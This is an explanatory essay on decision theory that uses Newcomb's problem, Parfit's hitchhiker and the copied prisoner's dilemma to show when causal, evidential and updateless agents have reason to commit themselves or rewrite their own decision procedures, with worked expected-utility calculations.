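# Causal and informational limits on what a self-modifying agent can commit to

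## What are the agents, predictors and commitments in question?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program; it needs only beliefs, preferences and a set of acts to choose from. Most choices concern the world outside the agent, but some concern the agent's own later behavior. A person can sign a contract, a government can issue a threat it cannot withdraw, and a program with access to its own code can change how it will choose tomorrow. Such commitments often benefit the agent because others act on what they expect it to do, and the size of the benefit depends on when the agent commits.

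The thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker is a simple case. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city for $1,000, which she would withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver won't be able to make her pay, but he can tell whether people are lying with 99% accuracy. The traveller cares only about her money and her life. She knows that once she is safe in the city she will gain nothing by paying, so she cannot honestly promise to. The driver sees this and leaves. She will keep her $1,000 but lose her life, which she values at $1,000,000, and she wishes she had bound herself earlier, for example by giving her bank an irrevocable order to pay any rescuer.

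"Earlier" could mean before someone else acted or before the agent learned something. Once the driver has read her face and left, no order to the bank will bring him back. If he misjudges her and takes her to the city anyway, she can still sign the order there, but she now knows that she is alive, and the danger that made the order worth signing is over. In the desert these two moments are close together, but in other cases one can happen without the other. A prediction can already be sealed in an envelope while the person it concerns doesn't know what it says, and a person can learn how a coin fell before anyone else has acted on the result.

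### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists compare acts by their expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome (in the problems below, dollars will do), and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has an example of how the weighting can go wrong. A student reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. His mistake is to forget that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities have to be those that hold *if* he performs the act:

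EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, and the sum runs over all of them.

Much of the disagreement in decision theory is about how to interpret the "if" in that formula. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), P(S if A) is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given the news that the agent performs the act. An EDT agent therefore chooses the act that, taken as evidence, gives the best expected outcome. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent holds fixed whatever the act does not cause and chooses the act with the best expected effects. The student should make the same choice under either theory, because studying is both a cause and a sign of passing.

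Newcomb's problem separates the two. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already prepared the opaque box and left. She put the million in it if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

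| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

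A CDT agent reasons that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Let p be its probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing it does now can change p, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The student's argument has the same form, but the CDT agent rejects that argument and thinks this one sound, because studying helps cause a pass, while taking the clear box does not empty the opaque one.

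EDT agents usually leave with the million and CDT agents usually leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT grant this. Their reply is that the predictor is rewarding irrational people: one-boxers get a better pair of boxes to choose from and then make the worse choice. They can also point to cases where acting on evidence looks foolish. In the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the standard reading an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. It loses the pleasure and is no safer for it. (Some refined versions of EDT escape this result, though they tend to end up taking both boxes as well.)

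Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a test that distinguishes the two problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares repeat it. The test offers a CDT agent a binding promise to take one box, effective before the predictor makes her prediction, and another not to smoke, effective before any cancer spreads. The agent will readily accept the first, because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and so to fill the box. It will reject the second, because it has no effect on the lesion. So a CDT agent that would take both boxes today may have had excellent reason to bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, and people who disagree about which choice is rational at the boxes can agree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a CDT position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

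### Commitments, policies and successors

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. "Pay the driver on reaching the city; if he drives off, save water" is a policy. An agent can judge whole policies in advance, or wait to see what happens and judge only the acts then available. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the two methods often agree. The methods may disagree when others respond to what they expect the agent to do. For example, paying in the city is a good policy for the hitchhiker to have, even though paying is a poor act once she is there.

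A *commitment* is a present act that settles what the agent will do later, leaving it no later choice. The hitchhiker's irrevocable order to her bank would be one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes the committed agent as having turned its future self into an automaton. Such an agent later takes one box without deciding to, because it made its only decision earlier.

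A commitment differs from an intention, however sincere. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, separates two meanings of "binding oneself". In the first, the agent has an extra act available that leads directly to the outcome of some course of action, with no further decisions along the way. In the second, the agent forms a plan and has the willpower to carry it through. Meacham argues that willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If the plan agrees with the theory at every step, the agent would have done the same things without it, and if the plan conflicts with the theory at some step, the agent will drop it there. The hitchhiker has this problem. She can intend to pay while she is in the desert, but she will decide again in the city, and the driver can foresee her decision. The bank order works because it leaves her no decision to make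 in the city. A commitment can also be partial, fixing what the agent does in one situation and leaving everything else free.

*Self-modification* is commitment by rewriting one's own decision procedure, or by building another agent that runs a different one. A program that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week might rewrite itself tonight to take only the opaque box. The resulting decision procedure is the *successor*, in this example the one-boxing program. An agent chooses its successor by expected utility, as it chooses anything else. If a CDT agent acts before the predictor does, rewriting itself causally affects what the predictor finds, so it expects the same amounts as an EDT agent would, $990,000 from a one-boxing successor and $11,000 from a two-boxing one. The successor that a CDT agent would choose is often called Son-of-CDT.

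### Logical dependence and updateless choice

CDT leaves out one kind of connection between an agent and the people who predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because the same sum determines both. *Logical dependence* is the link between an agent's choice and anything else that the same computation determines, whether or not one causes the other. (Yudkowsky and Soares call it subjunctive dependence.) A predictor who works from an accurate model of the agent is in effect running the agent's own reasoning, so her prediction depends logically on the choice. Unlike such a prediction, the smoking lesion is correlated with the choice but does not come from computing what the smoker will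 decide. Similarly, two calculators that both happen to be pink match in color only by coincidence.

The link is tightest when the other player is a copy of the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both players are the same deterministic program. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the other player cooperating, holds it fixed, and calculates that cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. It defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. The calculation included outcomes in which only one player defects, which were impossible because both players run the same program. Soares and Fallenstein note that even an imperfect predictor, one who is right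 90% of the time, is enough to create a problem of this type.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, a rival to CDT and EDT based on logical dependence. An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that output appears, including a predictor's mind. The agent cooperates with its copy and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it smokes in the lesion case. The theory is unfinished because the agent must reason about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do that.

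An *updateless* agent chooses a policy using the probabilities it held before it learned certain facts, and follows that policy after learning them. An updateless hitchhiker pays in the city because paying on arrival was part of the best policy given the probabilities she held in the desert. CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent sees that paying will cause nothing good. The EDT agent already knows that it is safe, so paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000.

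An updateless agent still uses what it observes. The hitchhiker has to notice that she has reached the city before she can act on the part of her policy that applies there. A comment on the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes learning, for such an agent, as reacting to new information the way its past self would have wanted. Updatelessness also differs from commitment. A hitchhiker who commits by giving an order to her bank needs a bank and has to think of the order in time, while an updateless hitchhiker needs neither.

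### The two cutoffs

Most puzzles about self-modification concern agents that are not updateless and must decide, at a particular moment, whether a commitment is worth making. Two limits apply to what a CDT agent in that position has reason to do.

The *causal cutoff* is the limit by which an agent treats a commitment as influencing only events that depend causally on making it. In an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 in the morning, and at 9 a predictor will forecast its behaviour in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a scan of the agent taken at 8, rewriting affects the scan and therefore the forecast, so the agent wants its successor to take one box. If the scan was taken at 6, rewriting cannot affect it, so the agent wants its successor to take both boxes. The 6 o'clock scan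 is a *snapshot*, a copy or description of the agent from before it modified itself. A snapshot can be just as good a basis for prediction, since a good predictor can work out from it how the agent will rewrite itself at 7. The forecast still depends logically on what the agent does, but a CDT agent gives that dependence no weight.

The *informational cutoff* is the limit that arises because an agent judges a commitment by its present beliefs, and so gives no weight to gains in possibilities it has already ruled out. Suppose an insurer offers in January to sell fire cover for the year just ended. A homeowner who can see her house standing has no reason to buy it, although she might gladly have bought it a year ago. She declines because she knows there was no fire, and no one has predicted her behaviour. Some theorists doubt that this limit is real, and *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism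 (and consistency)* includes a proposal for *retroactive* commitments, which an agent makes using the beliefs of an earlier self.

An agent on the wrong side of either cutoff may still be able to commit but see no reason to, so the common phrase "cannot commit" is misleading. The phrase does fit the hitchhiker in the desert, who would sign the bank order at once if she had any way of sending it. By contrast, Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that can rewrite itself at time 1 and is copied at time 2. Both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play the prisoner's dilemma at time 4. At time 1, a CDT program has good reason to turn itself into a cooperator, since the copy will then be a cooperator too and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it still has the same power over its own code at time 3 but doesn't use it. It now regards the copy as a separate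 agent whose behaviour it cannot affect, so by its present standard it would only lose by becoming a cooperator. An EDT agent in that position, with the same powers, would cooperate.

The distinction matters for how much blame CDT deserves. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have argued that when a decision theory leads to disaster only for agents who are unable to bind themselves, the theory is not at fault. Meacham rejects this defence. Even if the defence is sound, it suits the hitchhiker, who has no means of commitment, much better than the program at time 3, which has one. A CDT agent may even spend money to undo a commitment. In another of Arbital's examples, an agent that expects to face Newcomb's predictor pays an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot if it takes the clear box. After the prediction, if the agent unexpectedly gets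 the chance, it will pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

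## How does an agent decide what to turn itself into?

Installing a new decision procedure is an act like any other, so the formula for expected utility applies to it. Meacham writes that formula as a sum over possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might turn out. If the act is to install a policy π at time t, the formula becomes

Vₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(w if the agent installs π at t) × U(w)

The sum is over all worlds w, and U(w) is the utility of w. The agent computes Vₜ for every policy it could install and chooses the one with the highest Vₜ. It compares whole policies because its successor will need a response to every situation it might meet.

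Besides the utilities, the formula uses Pₜ, the agent's probabilities at t given everything it has learned so far, and the "if", a rule for adjusting those probabilities to the supposition that the agent installs π. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, contrasts two such rules with an example about watches. Someone who learns that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex has evidence that she is rich, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes, but buying one makes her poorer. An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence, like learning that she owns the Rolex, while a CDT agent treats it as something it brings about, like buying one.

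### Where the two cutoffs come from

The causal cutoff follows from the CDT reading of "if". Fusco states the property that matters here: when an agent is certain that a state S is causally independent of its acts, supposing any of those acts leaves the probability of S unchanged. So for any S that the installation does not affect,

Pₜ(S if the agent installs π at t) = Pₜ(S), whatever π is.

Suppose a predictor has already finished her work, and let S be the state in which she expected one-boxing. S has the same weight in the sum for every policy, so one policy can beat another by doing better when S holds or when it doesn't, but not by making S more likely.

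The informational cutoff follows from Pₜ. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent that learns a fact E replaces its old probabilities with its old probabilities *given* E. E then has probability 1, and every world in which E is false has probability 0. If the installation doesn't affect E, this holds for every policy the agent considers. Suppose the homeowner is offered fire cover for the year just ended, which costs $500 and would pay $200,000 after a fire. A year ago, she put the chance of a fire at 1%, so buying the cover then was worth 0.01 × $200,000 − $500, or $1,500. Now that she knows there was no fire, buying it is worth 0 × $200,000 − $500, a loss of $500.

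Buying insurance never changed the probability of a fire, so the causal cutoff, which removes the gain from making a good state more probable, played no part in her change of mind. The informational cutoff removes gains within states the agent has ruled out. It applies to EDT agents too, because a fact with probability 1 still has probability 1 given any act the agent might perform.

### Newcomb's problem by the formula

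Suppose a program can rewrite itself tonight, and Newcomb's predictor will examine it tomorrow. She is 99% accurate about whatever program she finds. The formula then has four worlds to add up:

| World | Utility | Probability if it installs a one-boxer | Probability if it installs a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full, takes one | $1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Box empty, takes one | $0 | 0.01 | 0 |
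| Box full, takes both | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Box empty, takes both | $1,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| **Vₜ** | | **$990,000** | **$11,000** |

If the predictor has already made her prediction, a full box is equally probable in both columns, and the program stays a two-boxer to get the extra $1,000. The utilities and the program's method of choosing are the same in the two cases.

A single expression covers both. Let Δ be the amount by which installing a one-boxer, instead of a two-boxer, raises the probability of a full box. Then

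Vₜ(one-boxer) − Vₜ(two-boxer) = $1,000,000 × Δ − $1,000

Δ is 0.98 if the agent modifies itself before the prediction and 0 if it does so afterwards. The one-boxing successor is better whenever Δ is above 0.001. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches the same threshold by considering a policy-maker who can set a whole population's decision theory, for example through education, and wants to maximize people's winnings. One-boxing theories do better only if setting them shifts the prediction by more than the small prize divided by the large one. A predictor who relies on age, sex and schooling may have an excellent record, but changing people's decision theory would not change those factors, so Δ is 0 and CDT does best. If she also watches eye movements or neural activity, which a person's decision theory might affect, Δ could be large.

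With a threshold this low, a CDT agent doesn't need to be confident that the predictor hasn't looked yet. If it gives that probability q, Δ is 0.98 × q, and a one-boxing successor is worth installing for any q above roughly 1 in 980. At 1 in 500, the expected gain is $960. The causal cutoff is therefore sharp only for an agent that knows whether the predictor has already looked.

An expensive commitment can still be worth buying. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Taking the second box then loses $1,000 overall, so even a CDT agent will leave it. The CDT agent signs only if the prediction hasn't been made yet. An EDT agent never signs, because it expects to take one box anyway. With a 99%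 accurate predictor, the contract would be worth up to $979,000 to the CDT agent, more than three times its price.

Even without a contract, thinking about the problem before the predictor fills the boxes might be enough to influence her prediction. Neal (2026) makes this point in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, although he defends two-boxing. He therefore requires that people have plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, since otherwise CDT and EDT might not disagree.

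### The standard that the successor inherits

A program may expect to face many tests besides Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask which decision procedure a CDT agent should install for all of them. Their answer depends on the fact that an unmodified CDT agent recalculates each time it has to choose. Suppose a predictor will examine the agent on Wednesday, and the agent will choose between the boxes on Friday. On Monday the agent calculates that it should take one box on Friday, but on Friday it calculates that it should take both, even though it wants money just as much as it did on Monday.

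Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences alone don't determine what an agent is trying to achieve. They use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen under each act. A CDT agent's target drifts because the agent rebuilds that method at every decision. The drift is a loss by the standard of the earlier target, so the agent would give something up to prevent it. At any time t, a CDT agent should therefore install a procedure that always chooses whatever is best according to the causal counterfactual constructed at t.

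Such a successor keeps weighing possibilities by Pₜ, so it is in effect updateless about everything it learns after t. If Wednesday's predictor used glass boxes, a successor installed on Monday would see a full box on Friday and still leave the $1,000 beside it. But the successor still takes into account everything the agent knew on Monday, and treats as fixed anything the installation could not affect.

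According to Soares and Fallenstein, the successor does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began earlier. Strictly, its performance depends on whether its installation affects the prediction, not on when the problem begins. If a predictor makes her forecast after Monday's installation but bases it on a scan from Sunday, the installation has no effect on the scan, and the successor takes both boxes, as Arbital's *Son of CDT* notes.

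Soares and Fallenstein conclude that AI designers can't leave a self-modifying system to find a good decision theory for itself, because it will judge each proposed repair by the target it already has. A contributor to the discussion of *Can you control the past* concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself. That conclusion assumes there is something to fix. A convinced two-boxer can accept the whole derivation and reply that the Sunday scan really is beyond the agent's influence, so the successor is right to treat it that way. The derivation does refute the hope that CDT agents would end up with the same decision procedure as their critics once they could rewrite themselves.

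### Varying the two ingredients separately

The "if" in the formula and the probabilities that go into it are independent of each other, so it is possible to change one and keep the other. An agent could count logical or evidential dependence as well as causal dependence. It could also use the probabilities it held originally, before it learned the facts in question. With the installation still taking place at t, that makes four agents:

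| | Probabilities held at t | Original probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal dependence** | CDT agent choosing a successor: both cutoffs | Updateless CDT: causal cutoff only |
| **Logical or evidential dependence** | EDT, or a version of functional decision theory that updates: informational cutoff only | Updateless or functional decision theory: neither cutoff |

Updateless CDT gives full weight to possibilities the agent has since ruled out, but it still treats a prediction made from an old copy of the agent's code as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein find that an agent using it resists an extortionist who reads its present code but gives in to one who works from a copy of its original code.

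An EDT agent has the opposite weakness. As long as it doesn't know what the Sunday scan predicted, it treats the prediction as likely to match whatever it installs on Monday. Everitt and colleagues show how much this ignorance matters by letting the agent look into the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent declines to look because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents, and it treats that future choice as evidence that the opaque box is probably empty. A CDT agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both boxes whatever it sees.

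The lower row of the table combines two kinds of dependence that give different results in the smoking lesion problem. They give the same result for accurate predictions from a snapshot, however, and that is enough to remove the causal cutoff.

An agent that faces neither cutoff should have nothing to gain from rewriting itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a version of this in *Understanding Trust*, for a form of Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* that combines updateless choice with evidential dependence. Some policies involve self-modification, such as a robot soldering its own circuits. For each such policy there is another with the same outward behavior and no modification: the robot pretends to solder, then acts as the altered robot would have acted. If utility depends only on outward behavior, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to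 modify itself. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem, however, can strictly prefer to do so.

The theorem needs the assumption about outward behavior because an environment could otherwise reward robots for soldering. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles its whole policy in one calculation. The agent therefore never has to trust a decision it will make later, and no realistic program could work out its entire policy at once.

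### Why choosing a policy is not enough

An agent can evaluate policies instead of acts without being updateless. The CDT agent in the formula does this and still faces both cutoffs. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain why in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event, with arrows from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each event. In Newcomb's problem, the decision D has a mechanism R, the agent's decision rule, and the predictor's way of predicting depends on R. Changing R therefore alters both the decision and the prediction, while changing D alone doesn't affect the prediction.

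CDT evaluates an act d, given an observation o, by E[U | do(D = d), o], where E is the expected value and "do" means setting a node from outside and following the effects along the arrows. An updateless agent evaluates a rule r by E[U | do(R = r)], which replaces D with R and drops the observation. A half-way agent would make only the first change and use E[U | do(R = r), o].

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if and only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the half-way agent sees it full, it compares rules but holds the full box fixed, so a rule of taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and a rule of taking both is worth $1,001,000. It therefore takes both, as CDT recommends. Its rule does influence the prediction, but the comparison leaves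 this out because it treats the box as already full. If the agent instead compares rules without conditioning on what it sees, and the predictor is 99% accurate, the rule "take one if it is full, both if it is empty" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Taking both in every case is worth $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent has to compare rules and also stop conditioning on its observations when it does so.

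They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which the first change makes any difference by itself. For a causal agent, the ordinary Newcomb problem seems to be one. The agent has no observations to stop conditioning on, yet in their own results CDT takes both boxes and updateless CDT takes one. The results differ because R has no date in the graph. An arrow from R to the prediction treats the rule as already in place when the predictor looked. If an agent first installs the rule at t, after the predictor has looked, there is no such arrow.

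Everitt and colleagues prove a result that fits this reading. Their model lets an agent intervene on its future acts but has no separate node for its rule. Given what has happened so far, a CDT agent in this model expects the same next observation whether it imagines fixing only its next act or its entire future policy. To gain anything from choosing a policy in advance, the agent needs a separate act that others can respond to, such as signing the contract.

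Dropping the observation does not remove the causal cutoff either. In MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, updateless CDT still defects against an exact copy, because in a physical causal graph the agent's rule has no effect on the copy's rule. Functional decision theory (FDT) needs a graph in which changing what the shared code computes changes both rules, and nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn the arrows of such a graph from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless form of EDT, which needs only ordinary correlations, is probably an adequate substitute. This theory and FDT seem to differ only in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers doubt are well defined.

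## Which predictions and commitments by others come too early to be influenced?

The program in Soares and Fallenstein's copying example can rewrite itself at time 1, before it is copied, and at time 3, afterward. A CDT program has reason to become a cooperator only at time 1. By time 3 it treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so it expects cooperating to lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other copy does.

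Even at time 1, the program can't install anything that would get it the lone defector's payoff of 3, provided that neither copy can tell which of them is the original. The cooperator it installs must also leave its own code alone at time 3. If it still used CDT to make decisions about its code, both it and its copy would switch back to defecting at time 3.

Soares and Fallenstein agree that an outside programmer who can change only one of the two programs at time 3, after the copying, should make it defect, because the other program will not change with it. The CDT program applies the same reasoning to its own code at time 3, even though the other copy is reaching its decision by the same steps. They think it would be prudent to cooperate even with a partner that matches the program's choice only 90% of the time. Cooperating would then bring an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting would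 bring 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

### Why the clock is only a rough guide

Arbital gives a general rule for the successor of a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. The successor follows *logical decision theory* (LDT) about correlations formed after 7 and CDT about correlations formed before 7. LDT is Arbital's term for the family of theories, including functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its own algorithm. The successor cooperates with a clone made at 8 and defects against a clone made at 6, even though the earlier clone gains the same power at 7 and rewrites itself in the same way. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which problems its successor will face, because the rule covers them all.

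The formula is a good approximation, but it uses clock time in place of causal dependence, and an event can come after 7 without being causally downstream of what happened at 7. Arbital's shorter article on Son-of-CDT is more exact. It says that the successor acts as if it controlled only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation.

The simplest example is a forecast made at 9 from the 6 o'clock scan. The agent's choice of successor cannot change the scan, so it installs a two-boxer. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

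Distance can put a prediction beyond the agent's influence, just as the use of an old scan can. Light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. If the agent rewrites itself on Earth at 7:00 and a predictor on Mars fills a box at 7:01 by Earth's clock, no signal from the rewriting can have reached her, even though she acted second by that clock. Under relativity, observers moving relative to one another could disagree about which event came first, but they would all agree that neither could have affected the other.

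Suppose the predictor has the scan from 6 and scans the agent again at 8. The second scan brings her forecast within the agent's influence, even if it only confirms what she expected, because she would have seen any other successor that the agent had installed. If she is 99% accurate, a one-boxing successor is then worth $990,000 to the agent, compared with $11,000 for a two-boxing one when she uses only the old scan. A CDT agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the second scan, even if it was sure that she already knew what she would find. An LDT agent would pay nothing, since it expects $990,000 either way.

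A distant reasoner may not need a snapshot. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that a player should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. If the universe is large enough, it contains similar reasoners in civilizations that will never be in contact with ours. Someone who cares what happens in those civilizations could take these reasoners' values into account, which would make it more likely that they do the same in return. A CDT agent sees no such gain, and neither would its successor, however early the agent installed it. People who doubt that the universe is that large, or who don't care about events so far away, can agree with the CDT agent without accepting CDT.

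### The cost of waiting

Once the agent has rewritten itself, its cutoff stays fixed, and Arbital notes that any agents its successor creates will keep the same cutoff. If the successor builds a new machine at noon, the machine will still check whether a predictor's knowledge depends on what happened at 7. This is because the successor judges its designs by the standard it received at 7, and by that standard a machine with a noon cutoff would do worse with every predictor who scanned the successor between 7 and noon.

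An agent that has not yet used its power to rewrite itself is in a worse position, because its cutoff gets later the longer it waits. If it rewrites itself at 9, it cannot influence a scan made at 8, and in the example above the delay costs it $979,000. A CDT agent that expects people to examine it therefore has good reason to rewrite itself at the first opportunity.

Meacham describes a case in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, so the agent never has an opportunity to influence it. The case is part of an argument about whether the wealth of one-boxers counts against CDT. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had tried to show that EDT faces the same objection. They made both boxes transparent, so that EDT and CDT agents alike take both and usually get $1,000, while people who take one box whatever they see usually get the million.

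Meacham replies that this parity disappears if we judge theories only by agents who can bind themselves, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's defence of standard decision theory requires. Before looking, an EDT agent with that ability will bind itself to taking one box, and it will usually end up rich. A CDT agent with the same ability sees no reason to use it if the predictor acted before the agent was born, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000, and the defence fails to protect CDT.

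A prediction made from a program's original source code is the program's equivalent of a prediction made before birth. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone who has that code can put the program into a problem that began in its causal past, and an extortionist might well do so. But if the programmer expects people to copy the code and use the copies for prediction, her choices when writing it still affect what they predict, so even a programmer who reasons causally should not design the program to use CDT. A prediction that comes too early for the program to influence may therefore not be too early for its programmer to influence.

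### Commitments that others have already made

Other people's commitments, like their predictions, can come too early to be influenced. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of $10, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. According to Arbital, if an LDT agent and a CDT agent know each other's code, the LDT agent will get $9 in either role. Suppose the CDT agent is the proposer and the LDT agent has settled on refusing anything below $9. The CDT agent offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing.

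Before making its offer, the proposer might consider turning itself into a program that never offers more than $5. If the responder has already read its old code and decided to hold out for $9, the change comes too late to affect her policy. She would refuse the $5, and the proposer would lose the $1 it could have kept. If she has yet to read the new code, the change might be worth making, since holding out for $9 would get her nothing. Even then it might fail, because she could still hold out. Arbital describes two LDT agents who each try to lock in their own terms and both end up with nothing, and it says that nobody has yet derived a solution to this bargaining problem from first principles.

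### When the agent isn't sure

An agent often won't know what a prediction is based on. Suppose a predictor never makes mistakes, and the agent assigns probability q to her reading the code it installs. Otherwise she uses an old scan, and the opaque box is full with probability p, whatever the agent installs.

| | She reads the new code (probability q) | She uses the old scan (probability 1 − q) |
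|---|---|---|
| Install a one-boxer | $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Install a two-boxer | $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Weighting the columns by their probabilities, the one-boxer comes out ahead by

q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In other words, committing to one box raises the expected prize by q times a million and gives up the $1,000 for certain. It pays whenever q is above 0.001, and p cancels out, so the agent doesn't need any opinion about what the old scan would lead her to predict. (With a 99% accurate predictor the threshold was slightly higher, about 1 in 980.)

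The threshold is much higher when the possible gain and loss are closer in size. In the copied program's prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates gains 1 if the copying has yet to happen and loses 1 if it has already happened. If the program assigns probability q to the copying having yet to happen, its expected gain from cooperating is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above 50%.

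The successor may also be able to find out, before it chooses, whether the predictor read the new code. If so, the agent can install a program that takes one box if she did and both boxes if she did not. This program earns q × $999,000 more on average than a plain two-boxer and never earns less, so it is worth installing for any q above zero. The threshold of 0.001 applies only to a successor that must act the same way in both cases.

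Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, finds a similar threshold by treating Newcomb's problem as a game in which the agent is unsure who moves first. An agent that values gambles at their average payoff takes one box if it is confident enough in the predictor, and both boxes otherwise. Weber measures this confidence by the probability the agent gives to the order of moves. The threshold applies to the choice between the boxes, so an agent that passes it needs no earlier commitment.

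A CDT agent might wonder whether it is the snapshot. A predictor could make her forecast by running the old copy and watching what it does, and the copy might not be able to tell that it is a copy. Let s be the agent's probability that it is the copy. One-boxing then has a probability s of causing the predictor to fill the box and a probability 1 − s of losing $1,000. If the copy cares how much money the original gets, one-boxing is better for any s above 1 in 1,001. This gives a CDT agent a causal reason to take one box even though the scan is old. It has no such reason if the predictor analyzes the code without running it, or if the agent can tell that it is the original.

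### Would a CDT agent build an LDT successor anyway?

An obvious objection to Arbital's formula is that a CDT agent ought to build an LDT successor and do well in every case. The CDT agent wants the successor that will cause it to have the most money, and LDT agents collect the million even from predictors who rely on old scans.

The objection is based on how rich LDT agents usually are, but a CDT agent deciding whether to build one considers how much richer it expects to become by doing so. If the prediction comes from an old scan, the CDT agent expects p × $1,000,000 from an LDT successor and $1,000 more from one that takes both boxes, because its choice of successor can't change whether the box is full. The objection would succeed if building an LDT successor led the predictor to revise her forecast, but then the prediction would depend on the installation, and the successor in Arbital's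 formula would take one box too.

Simplicity is a better argument for an LDT successor. A program that follows Arbital's formula must contain everything LDT needs for the later correlations, plus a test of whether each correlation depends on what happened at 7. Suppose the test costs $5,000 to design. By the CDT agent's estimate, plain LDT loses $1,000 in each problem based on an old scan, so the agent should leave the test out if it expects fewer than five such problems. Uncertainty also makes the test less useful. With Newcomb's prizes, even a successor that has the test will take one box unless it is at least 99.9% sure that the prediction came too early to be influenced.

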